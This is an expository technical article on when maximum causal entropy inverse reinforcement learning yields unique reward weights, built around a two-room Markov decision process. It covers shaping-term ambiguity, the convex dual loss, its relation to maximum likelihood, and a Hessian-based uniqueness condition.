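# When maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives unique reward weights, and what that uniqueness shows

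## What does it mean for a learned reward to be unique?

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a numerical score for what an agent does, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, such as a log of a driver's turns or a pilot's handling of a helicopter, and infers the reward function behind it. This is useful because some tasks, such as walking and driving, are easy for people to do but hard to score by formula, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

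Many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this degeneracy and treats it as a key issue. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every way of acting is optimal, so that reward is consistent with anything an agent might do. Yet maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method, often returns exactly one answer. It considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features the analyst has chosen, and among those there is often a single best set of weights.

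### Two rooms

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, below 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Throughout, the sets of states and actions are finite and the horizon is infinite, meaning that the process never stops.

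A small example has two rooms, x and y, and two actions, stay and go. Stay always keeps the agent where it is, and go always takes it to the other room. The discount factor is 0.5, the agent starts in x, and the true reward is 1 for each step spent in y, whatever the agent does there. A reward in this example consists of four numbers, one for each pair of room and action. In the order (x, stay), (x, go), (y, stay), (y, go), the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 1).

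An agent that cared only about reward would go to y at once and stay there forever, for a total of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. Real demonstrators are less consistent, and maximum causal entropy methods allow for this by assuming that the demonstrator also gains something from randomising. The entropy of a choice measures how evenly probability is spread over the actions. It is 0 if the agent is certain to take one action, and log 2, about 0.69, if it chooses between two with equal probability. Causal entropy is the expected discounted sum of these action entropies, each conditioned only on what the agent knows when it acts. The soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus causal entropy. The weight on the entropy is called the temperature and is always 1 here.

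Three equations describe the soft-optimal policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state, V(s) is the best total (reward plus entropy) the agent can expect from state s, and Q(s, a), the soft Q-value, is the same total if the agent begins with action a. Actions with higher soft Q-values get higher probability, but every action has some chance of being chosen.

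In the two-room example, the agent can reach either room next from either room, so the only advantage of y is the 1 it yields now, and these equations give V(y) = V(x) + 1. Discounting halves that advantage, so being in y at the next step is worth 0.5 more than being in x. The demonstrator therefore leaves x, or stays in y, with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5), or about 62.2%. Its expected reward is 0.622 and its causal entropy is 1.326, for a total of 1.948, well above the total of 1 for an agent that goes straight to y and stays there.

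A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers the analyst computes from the state and action: r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + … + θ_d f_d(s, a). The coefficients θ are the reward weights, and the feature span is the set of all rewards that different weights can produce. The feature expectation is the expected discounted sum of each feature along a trajectory. For example, if the only feature is "is in y", the feature expectation is 0.622, because the demonstrator is in y with probability 0.622 at every step after the start and the discounts on those steps add up to 1.

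A policy's expected reward is θ times its feature expectation. An imitator that matches the demonstrator's feature expectation therefore gets the same expected reward as the demonstrator under every reward in the span of the features, whichever weights are right. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of reasoning to guarantee performance close to the expert's, but they conceded that their algorithm might never recover the expert's reward. Good imitation is therefore not evidence that the learned reward is right.

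### Rewards that cannot change behaviour

Some changes to a reward make no difference to what the agent does. Choose any number ψ(s) for each state. The corresponding shaping term is

u(s, a) = ψ(s) − γ E[ψ(s′)]

or, in words, the number for the current state minus the discounted expected number for the next one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that adding a difference of this kind preserves the optimal policy. (The usual convention has the opposite sign, which is harmless because ψ is arbitrary.) They were not thinking about inference. Designers often give a learning agent extra rewards as hints along the way, and Ng and colleagues wanted to know which hints are safe. Some well-known bugs, they found, came from hints that were not of this form.

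The reason is a telescoping sum. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping terms it collects add up to

[ψ(s₀) − γψ(s₁)] + γ[ψ(s₁) − γψ(s₂)] + γ²[ψ(s₂) − γψ(s₃)] + …

The −γψ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the γψ(s₁) from the next, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps this leaves ψ(s₀) − γᵀψ(s_T), and the second term goes to zero as T grows because γ is below 1. If outcomes are uncertain, the same cancellation happens in expectation. The total is ψ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), suggest thinking of the potential as credit assigned to each state, which shifts the value of every policy from that state by the same amount.

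Causal entropy depends only on the policy, so the shaping term does not change it. Every policy's score from a given state s shifts by the same amount, ψ(s), so the best policy stays the best. The equations above give the same result. V(s) and Q(s, a) both rise by ψ(s) for every action, so the difference between them, which determines the action probabilities, does not change.

When ψ is 1 in room x and 0 in room y, the shaping term for (x, stay) is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For (x, go), the agent moves to y, so the term is 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1. The full vector is (0.5, 1, 0, −0.5). If ψ is instead 0 in x and 1 in y, the vector is (0, −0.5, 0.5, 1). Any other ψ gives a linear combination of these two vectors, so they span the shaping subspace U, the set of all shaping terms for this world.

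| State and action | Next room | True reward | Shaping term, ψ = 1 in x only | Shaping term, ψ = 1 in y only | True reward minus twice the last shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, stay | x | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x, go | y | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| y, stay | y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y, go | x | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The sum of the two shaping vectors is 0.5 in every entry, so raising all rewards by a constant is itself a kind of shaping. (That depends on the infinite horizon. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity models, warns that constants are innocuous only if the agent cannot alter how long an episode lasts.)

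The reward in the last column of the table, (0, 1, 0, −1), gives nothing for being in y, but it gives 1 for entering y and takes 1 away for leaving. Under this reward V(y) is 2 lower than before, at 0.948, while V(x) is still 1.948. Going from x now has a soft Q-value of 1 + 0.474 = 1.474 and staying has 0.974. The gap is still 0.5, so the agent again goes 62.2% of the time. However long an observer watches, they cannot tell from behaviour whether the agent is rewarded for being in y or rewarded for entering it and penalised for leaving.

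It is natural to wonder whether there are still other rewards hiding in the same behaviour. For soft-optimal policies the answer is no, and the proof is short. Taking logs in the third equation and substituting the first gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

If two rewards induce the same policy, subtracting one such equation from the other cancels the log π terms and leaves a shaping term, with ψ equal to the difference between the two value functions. So two rewards are observationally equivalent, meaning that they induce the same soft-optimal policy in the observed environment, exactly when they differ by a shaping term. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of consumers and workers that are mathematically equivalent to the one used here.

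Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give an equivalent result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For any policy that gives every action positive probability and any value function, exactly one reward produces both. They also measure the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but a policy has only n(k − 1) free numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. In the two rooms, the reward has four entries and the policy determines two numbers, so the remaining two are the dimensions of U.

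Entropy has already removed much of the ambiguity. Doubling the reward doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that simply maximises reward, but it makes a soft-optimal agent act more consistently. With (0, 0, 2, 2), the probability of going from x rises from 62.2% to 73.1%. We can infer the size of the reward from this behaviour only because we know the temperature. If the temperature were also free, a larger reward with proportionally more noise would produce the same behaviour as the original, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* also notes.

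### Policy, weights and reward

"The learned reward is unique" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

It might mean that the fitted policy is unique. Each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy, which Kang derives from the fact that the equations for Q have a single solution. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal for a pure reward-maximiser, but a soft-optimal agent still has only one policy, which takes each of the two actions in every room with probability one half. A unique policy is enough for someone who wants to copy the demonstrator in the same environment.

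It might instead mean that the weights are unique within the feature span. Suppose an analyst uses only the feature "is in y". The candidate rewards are (0, 0, θ, θ), and the probability of choosing y next is 1/(1 + e^(−θ/2)). This probability rises with θ, so only θ = 1 gives 62.2%. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) give a finite-horizon condition under which the best weights are unique for any linear reward class. They call it a "global identifiability condition". "Global" is accurate for weight vectors, but the condition does not cover rewards outside the span.

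In the strongest sense, a learned reward is unique if no other reward of any kind fits the behaviour equally well. Behaviour in a single environment can never establish this, because adding a shaping term always gives another reward that fits equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes how this makes the fitting objective flat along a whole subspace when every reward is allowed.

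Cao and colleagues stress that people usually want the actual reward so they can predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change. The ambiguity would matter much less if they only wanted to reproduce behaviour they had already seen. For example, agents with the rewards (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, −1) behave identically until someone rebuilds room x so that both actions lead to y. The first agent then has no reason to prefer either action in x and picks each half the time. The second still gets 1 for go and 0 for stay, so it picks go 73.1% of the time.

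The analyst with the single feature found θ = 1, which gives the true reward. The rival reward (0, 1, 0, −1) fits the demonstrations just as well, but the analyst could not have found it because no value of θ makes (0, 0, θ, θ) equal to it. Does uniqueness of the weights within a feature span then help identify the demonstrator's reward among all possible rewards, or does it only reflect which rewards the analyst left out?

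## How does matching feature expectations produce reward weights?

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal reward doesn't settle which imitator to pick, because usually many policies match the demonstrator's feature expectation.

The two rooms show how many. The only feature is "is in y", and the demonstrator's feature expectation is 0.6225. Write p for the probability of leaving x, q for the probability of staying in y, and m for the discounted number of visits to y. The discounts 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … add up to 2, so visits to x come to 2 − m. Every visit to y follows a step from x or from y, which gives m = 0.5 × (p(2 − m) + qm), or m = 2p/(2 + p − q). Every pair with p = 0.452 × (2 − q) therefore has the demonstrated feature expectation. Here are three of them:

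| Policy | Leaves x | Stays in y | Feature expectation | Discounted changes of room | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0.6225 | 1.09 | 1.326 |
| Settler | 49.7% | 90% | 0.6225 | 0.75 | 1.157 |
| Bouncer | 90.4% | 0% | 0.6225 | 1.87 | 0.436 |

All three receive 0.6225θ under any reward of the form (0, 0, θ, θ). But a reward of 1 for each change of room, which is outside the span, would give the bouncer two and a half times as much as the settler.

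### Why the entropy has to be causal

In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing among the candidates by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probability distribution with the highest entropy from all those consistent with the data. The intuition is that this distribution adds no assumptions beyond what the data require. Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal defence. Suppose a forecaster is scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and an adversary picks the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. The forecaster then minimises the worst-case expected loss by predicting with the maximum entropy distribution. In the two rooms, predicting with the demonstrator's policy gives an expected discounted log loss of 1.326 on each of the three agents in the table, so the adversary gains nothing by switching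 between them.

The 2008 method maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, including the states. This is harmless if transitions are deterministic, since all the randomness then comes from the agent's choices. If transitions are random, the entropy of a trajectory is the entropy of the transitions plus the causal entropy of the actions. Maximising this sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes, whether or not the demonstrator preferred them. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey switched to causal entropy, which leaves out the transition entropy.

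Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example adapted from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route that takes two steps, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. If we apply the 2008 model here, each trajectory's weight is the exponential of its total reward times the probability of its transitions. With a discount factor of 0.2, the safe route has weight e^0.2 = 1.22, the successful shortcut has 0.5 × e = 1.36, and the failed shortcut has almost none. The model therefore predicts a successful shortcut 53% of the time and a failed one almost never. No real agent could behave this way, because the shortcut fails half the time. Its expected reward is −49.5, against 0.2 for the safe route. Conditioning only on what the agent knows when it acts removes the error.

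Causal entropy also has a computational advantage. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), which deals with agents that cannot fully observe their state, notes that ordinary entropy involves the policy's future decisions at each step. Maximising ordinary entropy is a non-convex problem even when the agent fully observes its state, but maximising causal entropy has a convex formulation.

### From multipliers to weights

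The method starts from a problem that does not mention rewards at all:

maximise H(π) over all policies π, subject to F(π) = F_D

H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, F(π) is its feature expectation, and F_D is the demonstrated feature expectation. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025), which studies very large populations of agents, uses this formulation for an infinite discounted horizon.

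The reward comes in through the standard technique for constrained problems, Lagrange multipliers. Instead of insisting that the features match, we charge a price θᵢ for each unit of mismatch in feature i:

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · (F(π) − F_D)

For a fixed θ, the term θ · F_D is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises Λ is the one that maximises H(π) + θ · F(π). This is causal entropy plus the expected discounted sum of θ · f(s, a). An agent that maximises causal entropy plus expected discounted reward has the same objective if its reward is θ · f(s, a). The multiplier on a mismatch in each feature is therefore also the reward weight on that feature. Gleave and Toyer call this reading of the multipliers "(somewhat) justified" because the resulting equations closely resemble those of ordinary planning.

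It is worth seeing where those equations come from. Suppose the agent is in some state and knows the soft Q-value Q(a) of each action. It has to choose probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

and sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives Q(a) − log π(a) − 1 + μ = 0, where μ is the multiplier for the sum. So log π(a) is Q(a) plus a constant, and the probabilities sum to 1 only if that constant is −log Σ exp Q. Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives a maximum of log Σ exp Q, which is V(s). This is the soft-optimal policy from the previous section.

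With a finite horizon, which Gleave and Toyer assume for most of their derivation, we compute V and Q at the last step and work backwards. With an infinite horizon, we start from any guess for V and apply the equations repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the error by at most γ, so every starting guess leads to the same solution. The solution is unique here because V is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials and γ is below 1, although Gleave and Habryka (2018) caution in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that soft equations of this type can have several solutions.

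### The dual loss and its gradient

For each θ, the largest value of Λ is

L(θ) = V_θ(s₀) − θ · F_D

where V_θ(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state under the reward with weights θ. This is the dual loss, and the method returns the weights that minimise it.

The original problem was a maximisation, but we minimise L(θ) because every θ gives an upper bound on the entropy we are trying to maximise, and minimising L finds the lowest such bound. If a policy matches the demonstrated features, the penalty in Λ is zero and Λ equals the policy's causal entropy. L(θ) is the maximum of Λ over all policies, so it can never be lower than the entropy of any matching policy. If the soft-optimal policy for some θ matches the features, its entropy equals L(θ), so no other matching policy can have higher entropy.

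The dual loss is also easy to minimise. For any one policy, Λ is a linear function of θ. L takes the highest of these linear functions at each point, and a maximum of linear functions is always convex, so a descent method cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. Its gradient is

∇L(θ) = F(π_θ) − F_D

or, in words, the model's feature expectation minus the demonstrated one. A change in θ also changes the soft-optimal policy π_θ, but that policy is already the best one for θ, so small changes to it have no first-order effect on the value. Only the direct effect of the weights on the reward is left.

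This gives a simple loop, which Gleave and Toyer write out as an algorithm:

1. Solve the soft equations for the current weights.
2. Run the resulting policy forward through the known transition probabilities to find its feature expectation.
3. Add to the weights a step size times the demonstrated feature expectation minus the model's, and go back to step 1 until the weights settle.

If the model spends too little time in y, for example, the weight on being in y goes up.

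In the two rooms we can do all of this by hand. With reward θ for being in y, V(y) = V(x) + θ. From x, staying has a soft Q-value of 0.5V(x), and going has 0.5V(x) + θ/2. Therefore V(x) = 0.5V(x) + log(1 + exp(θ/2)), and

V(x) = 2 log(1 + exp(θ/2))

L(θ) = 2 log(1 + exp(θ/2)) − 0.6225θ

The gradient is 1/(1 + exp(−θ/2)) − 0.6225, where the first term is the model's probability of heading for y from either room.

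| θ | Probability of heading for y | Dual loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 1.386 | −0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.5622 | 1.341 | −0.060 |
| 1 | 0.6225 | 1.326 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7311 | 1.382 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.8176 | 1.535 | 0.195 |

The loss reaches its minimum at the true weight, θ = 1, where it equals the demonstrator's causal entropy of 1.326, as the ceiling argument requires. Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 8, descent reaches θ = 0.980 after one step and 0.999 after two.

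Convergence is usually slower, but *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) proves a guarantee for a closely related dual problem. With a small enough constant step size, the loss after k steps exceeds the minimum by at most a constant divided by k. The proof assumes that some finite weight vector attains the minimum, which is not always true.

### Only one policy fits

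Gleave and Toyer warn that the constrained problem is not convex in general. Heim (2019) reports in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method's inventors showed their problem to be convex. Both claims can be true, because convexity depends on which quantities we treat as the unknowns.

Suppose first that the unknowns are the action probabilities. One agent always stays in x, and another always goes, alternating between the rooms. Their feature expectations are 0 and 0.5 + 0.125 + … = 2/3, which average to 1/3. The policy halfway between them picks each action with probability one half, and its feature expectation is 0.5. The two values differ because the action probabilities also determine how often the agent is in each room. Feature expectations are therefore not linear in the policy, and mixing two policies that match the demonstrations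 can give a policy that doesn't match them.

We can avoid this problem by working with the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the agent visits each state-action pair. In the order (x, stay), (x, go), (y, stay), (y, go), the agent that always stays has the occupancy measure (2, 0, 0, 0) and the one that alternates has (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3). Their average is (1, 2/3, 0, 1/3), which has a feature expectation of exactly 1/3. There is a policy that produces this average, and we can recover that policy by dividing each entry by the total for its room. It leaves x with probability (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.4 and always leaves y.

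Not every list of non-negative numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The visits to each state have to equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow arriving from elsewhere, including from the state itself. These conditions are linear, and so is the condition that the features match. The causal entropy becomes

−Σ μ(s, a) log(μ(s, a)/μ(s))

where μ(s, a) is the occupancy of a state-action pair and μ(s) is the total for the state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that any strictly convex penalty on the policy, of which negative entropy is one example, stays strictly convex when we rewrite it in terms of the occupancy measure.

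Exactly one occupancy measure has the highest entropy among those that match the features. Suppose two different ones tied for the highest. Their average would also match the features, because matching is a linear condition, and it would have more entropy than either, because entropy is strictly concave. So neither could have had the highest entropy. Dividing the best occupancy measure by its state totals gives the one best policy.

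The division is undefined (0/0) for a state with no visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assign equal probabilities to the actions in such a state and say that this choice is arbitrary. A soft-optimal policy gives every action positive probability, so it visits every state that the agent can reach. The arbitrary choice therefore affects only unreachable states, and the fitted policy is unique on all the others.

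A state that is missing from the demonstrations may still be reachable. The same weights determine the reward in states the demonstrator visited and states it didn't, so in an unseen but reachable state the fitted policy still favours the actions with higher soft Q-values. Heim's claim that the learned policy should choose evenly among actions in any state that never appears in a demonstration is therefore not true in general.

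The result also applies when several weight vectors minimise the dual loss. The gradient is zero at each of them, so each has a soft-optimal policy that matches the feature expectations and therefore reaches the maximum entropy. Since only one policy does so, all the minimising weight vectors produce the same behaviour in every reachable state, even if they give different rewards.

### Is this the same as maximum likelihood?

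A statistician might approach the problem differently and ask which weights make the demonstrated actions most probable. This turns out to be almost the same method. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reward gives the log probability of each action along a trajectory:

log π(a|s) = θ · f(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Multiplying the term for step t by γᵗ and summing over all steps gives what Gleave and Toyer call a discounted likelihood. If each next state has the value the agent expected, the V terms cancel as a shaping term would, leaving θ times the trajectory's discounted feature sum, minus V(s₀). Averaged over the demonstrations, this is minus the dual loss, so it has the same gradient as the dual loss apart from the sign. When γ is below 1, the discounted likelihood isn't the probability of anything, because it raises the probabilities of later actions to ever smaller powers.

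If transitions are random, the next state may be better or worse than the agent expected, and the cancellation leaves a remainder that measures this difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show, for a finite horizon without discounting, that the remainder averages to zero over all the trajectories the demonstrator might produce, so the two methods have the same minimisers with unlimited data. With deterministic transitions the remainder is always zero, so the methods also agree in every finite sample. In the two rooms, for instance, if a batch of demonstrations had a feature expectation of 0.6 instead of 0.6225, both methods would return θ = 2 log(0.6/0.4) = 0.81.

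With random transitions and a finite sample, they can differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps and two states, 1 and 2. The agent starts in state 1. Action a always takes it to state 2, and action b takes it to either state with equal probability. There is no reward at the first step. At the second step, action a gives a reward of θ₁ in state 1 and θ₂ in state 2, and action b gives no reward. In the only demonstration, the agent chose b, landed in state 2 and then chose a.

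The table shows the negative log-likelihood they report at two pairs of weights and at the midpoint between them. The last column shows the dual loss for the same demonstration, derived from their formulas.

| θ₁, θ₂ | Negative log-likelihood | Dual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 1.2919 | 0.3463 |
| −1, 3 (midpoint) | 1.6431 | 0.2755 |
| −4, 2 | 1.4802 | 0.4259 |

The negative log-likelihood is higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so it is not convex here, and descent on it may stop at a point that is not the global minimum. The dual loss, by contrast, is lower at the midpoint than at either end.

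The two columns differ because the likelihood accounts for the agent choosing a gamble when it could have gone to state 2 for certain. The dual loss depends only on the features the agent ended up collecting, as though it had planned to land in state 2. With many demonstrations the good and bad luck even out, but in small samples some of that luck remains as noise in the dual loss, which is the tradeoff for its convexity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could make better use of the data in such cases. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute when transitions are random.

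Gleave and Habryka describe the two methods as equivalent without qualification, although the agent in their own gridworld experiments moves off course 20% of the time. Gleave and Toyer do point out that the argument fails for a finite sample, but they consider it a reasonable approximation when there are many demonstrations.

### What entropy settles

Gleave and Habryka introduce the method by saying that "maximum causal entropy chooses a single reward function". It does rule out many candidates. For example, it rules out the zero reward, whose soft-optimal policy has a feature expectation of 0.5 instead of 0.6225. It also rules out some rewards whose soft-optimal policies match the feature expectation. The settler in the first table has the right feature expectation and is soft-optimal for the reward log π(a|s), about (−0.69, −0.70, −0.11, −2.30), but its causal entropy is 1.157, below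 the maximum of 1.326.

The sentence is wrong about what maximising entropy chooses. Entropy is a property of policies, so two rewards that induce the same policy have the same entropy. The true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) and its rival (0, 1, 0, −1) both lead to a causal entropy of 1.326, so maximising entropy cannot favour one over the other. Heim similarly presents maximum entropy as the solution to many rewards explaining the same behaviour.

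*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of events more accurately, for agents whose objective is long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. Its method selects the policy with the most causal entropy among those that match the feature expectations, and the reward then follows implicitly from the matching constraint.

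In the two rooms, the method would return θ = 1 even if the settler or the bouncer had produced the data, because all three give the same feature expectation. Of the policies that match it, the one with the highest causal entropy leaves x and stays in y 62.2% of the time. The method returns the reward (0, 0, 1, 1) rather than its rival because the only multiplier in the problem applies to the feature for being in y.

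## When is there exactly one best weight vector?

Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum, but there can be more than one. A gutter, for example, has a whole line of lowest points because it curves from side to side but not along its length. Whether the reward weights are unique therefore depends on whether the dual loss curves in every direction, as a bowl does.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures the curvature of the dual loss L. If v is a direction in weight space, meaning a list of changes to the weights, then vᵀ∇²L(θ)v is the curvature along v at the point θ. For a convex loss, this curvature is never negative, and the kernel of the Hessian is the set of directions in which the curvature is zero.

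### Differentiating twice

The demonstrations enter the dual loss L(θ) = V_θ(s₀) − θ · F_D only through a term that is linear in θ, so all the curvature comes from the soft value V_θ(s₀). The soft equations contain the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which Gleave and Toyer describe as a "soft" maximum over the actions. Unlike an ordinary maximum, it has no kinks, and we can differentiate it any number of times.

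Differentiating the soft equations once with respect to the weights gives

∇V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) ∇Q(s, a)

∇Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ E[∇V(s′)]

These are the equations for the expected discounted sum of features along a trajectory, so ∇V(s) is that sum from state s onwards under the soft-optimal policy. We write F(s) for ∇V(s) and F(s, a) for ∇Q(s, a), which is the same sum if the agent begins with action a. At the starting state, F(s₀) is the model's feature expectation, which appears in the gradient of the dual loss.

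The difference between the two sums is the feature advantage:

A(s, a) = F(s, a) − F(s)

The feature advantage of action a in state s has one entry per feature, which measures how much the expected future sum of that feature changes if the agent takes a instead of drawing an action from its policy. In each state, the feature advantages average to zero over the policy's actions. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the feature advantage is also the derivative of the action's log probability with respect to the weights, so an action has a positive advantage in a feature if slightly raising that feature's weight makes the action more likely.

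Now we differentiate the equation for ∇V(s) again. The derivative of π(a|s) is π(a|s)A(s, a), so the product rule gives

∇²V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) A(s, a)F(s, a)ᵀ + γ E[∇²V(s′)]

where the last expectation is over both the action and the next state. We can replace F(s, a) by A(s, a) + F(s). The F(s) part drops out because the advantages average to zero, leaving Σₐ π(a|s) A(s, a)A(s, a)ᵀ. This is the average outer product of the feature advantage with itself, a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the advantage in feature i times the advantage in feature j. The equation therefore says that the curvature at s is this matrix plus γ times the expected curvature at the next state. Applying it over and over from the starting state gives the Hessian:

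∇²L(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)A(sₜ, aₜ)ᵀ]

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove this result for a finite horizon without discounting. They also show that the Hessian equals the Fisher information of the trajectories multiplied by the temperature. Fisher information measures how much can be learned about a parameter from data. It is the expected outer product of the derivative of the log probability with itself, so it is large when small changes in the parameters noticeably change the probabilities. With discounting, the Hessian is the sum of the Fisher information of the separate decisions, with less weight on later ones. This weighted sum equals the Fisher information of demonstrations that have a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step.

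In the two rooms with the single feature "is in y", the agent's future feature sum is 0.5 higher if it heads for y than for x, and it heads for y with probability 0.6225. The average squared advantage at each step is therefore 0.25 × 0.6225 × 0.3775 = 0.0588. The discounts add up to 2, so the curvature is 0.1175, which is positive, and θ = 1 is the only minimum.

### Flat directions are shaping terms

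Multiplying the Hessian by v on both sides gives

vᵀ∇²L(θ)v = E[Σₜ γᵗ (v · A(sₜ, aₜ))²]

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. The soft-optimal policy visits every reachable state-action pair with positive probability, so v is in the kernel exactly when v · A(s, a) = 0 for every such pair.

This condition has a simple meaning in terms of rewards. Changing the weights by v adds v · f(s, a) to the reward, and we can call this the reward that v generates. The central result is that **v lies in the kernel exactly when the reward it generates is a shaping term on every reachable state-action pair.**

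To prove it, suppose first that v · A(s, a) = 0 on all reachable pairs, and define ψ(s) = v · F(s). This is the expected discounted sum of the generated reward from state s. If the agent begins with action a, the same sum is v · f(s, a) + γ E[ψ(s′)]. The advantage is zero, so the two sums are equal, and

v · f(s, a) = ψ(s) − γ E[ψ(s′)]

which is a shaping term.

For the other direction, suppose v generates a shaping term with some ψ on all reachable pairs. From a reachable state the agent can only move to other reachable states, so the telescoping sum applies, and the expected total from s is ψ(s) whatever the agent does. Therefore v · A(s, a) = 0 for every reachable pair (s, a), which completes the proof.

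This is Corollary B.3 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), adapted to an infinite discounted horizon. The original has a finite horizon and also covers infinite sets of states and actions, where "reachable" has to be restated in terms of probability zero.

Whether v generates a shaping term depends on the features, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the starting state, but not on the weights θ. The Hessian's kernel is therefore the same at every θ, even though the rest of the Hessian changes with θ. So if the loss curves in every direction at one θ, it does so at every θ, which is why Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can call their condition "global" although they state it only at the best weights.

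If the loss has a minimum, it is unique exactly when no nonzero weight vector v generates a shaping term on the reachable pairs. When no such v exists, two weight vectors cannot tie for the minimum, because the loss would be strictly lower halfway between them. Now suppose such a v does exist, and let θ* be a minimum. The curvature along v is zero at every point on the line through θ* in the direction v, so the loss is linear along that line. A linear function with a minimum on an infinite line must be constant, so every point on the line is also a minimum.

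The dual loss may have no minimum. If the demonstrator in the two rooms always headed for y, for example, the loss would keep falling as θ grew. Random transitions can also leave the loss without a minimum when there is a flat direction v. The demonstrated total of a shaping term is ψ(s₀) on average, but in a finite sample it can be higher or lower by chance. The loss along v is then linear with a nonzero slope, so descent keeps moving along v indefinitely. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prevent this drift by removing the flat directions from the loss before minimising it. They note that the removal doesn't change the loss when transitions are deterministic.

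Two kinds of flat direction are trivial. The first arises when the analyst lists the same feature twice. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount then adds zero to the reward, which is the shaping term with ψ = 0, so the weights are not unique, although the reward might be. The second arises when a feature is nonzero only in states the agent can never reach. Its weight can take any value, which makes the reward itself ambiguous, but only in those states.

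### Two features that record the same thing

A flat direction can be much harder to spot. Suppose the analyst of the two rooms uses two features, "being in y" and "next room is y". Their values for (x, stay), (x, go), (y, stay) and (y, go) are (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Neither feature is a shaping term or a multiple of the other.

Heading for y instead of x raises the future sum of the first feature by 0.5 and that of the second by 1. The feature advantage of heading for y is therefore (0.5, 1) times 0.3775, and that of heading for x is (0.5, 1) times −0.6225. Both lie along the same line, so every outer product in the Hessian is a multiple of the same matrix. At the solution,

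∇²L = 0.4700 × ((0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 1))

where the inner brackets are the rows and 0.4700 is 2 × 0.6225 × 0.3775.

This matrix maps the direction (1, −0.5) to zero, because 0.25 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0 and 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. The direction's reward is the first feature minus half the second, or (0, −0.5, 0.5, 1). This reward is the shaping term with ψ = 1 in y only, as the theorem requires.

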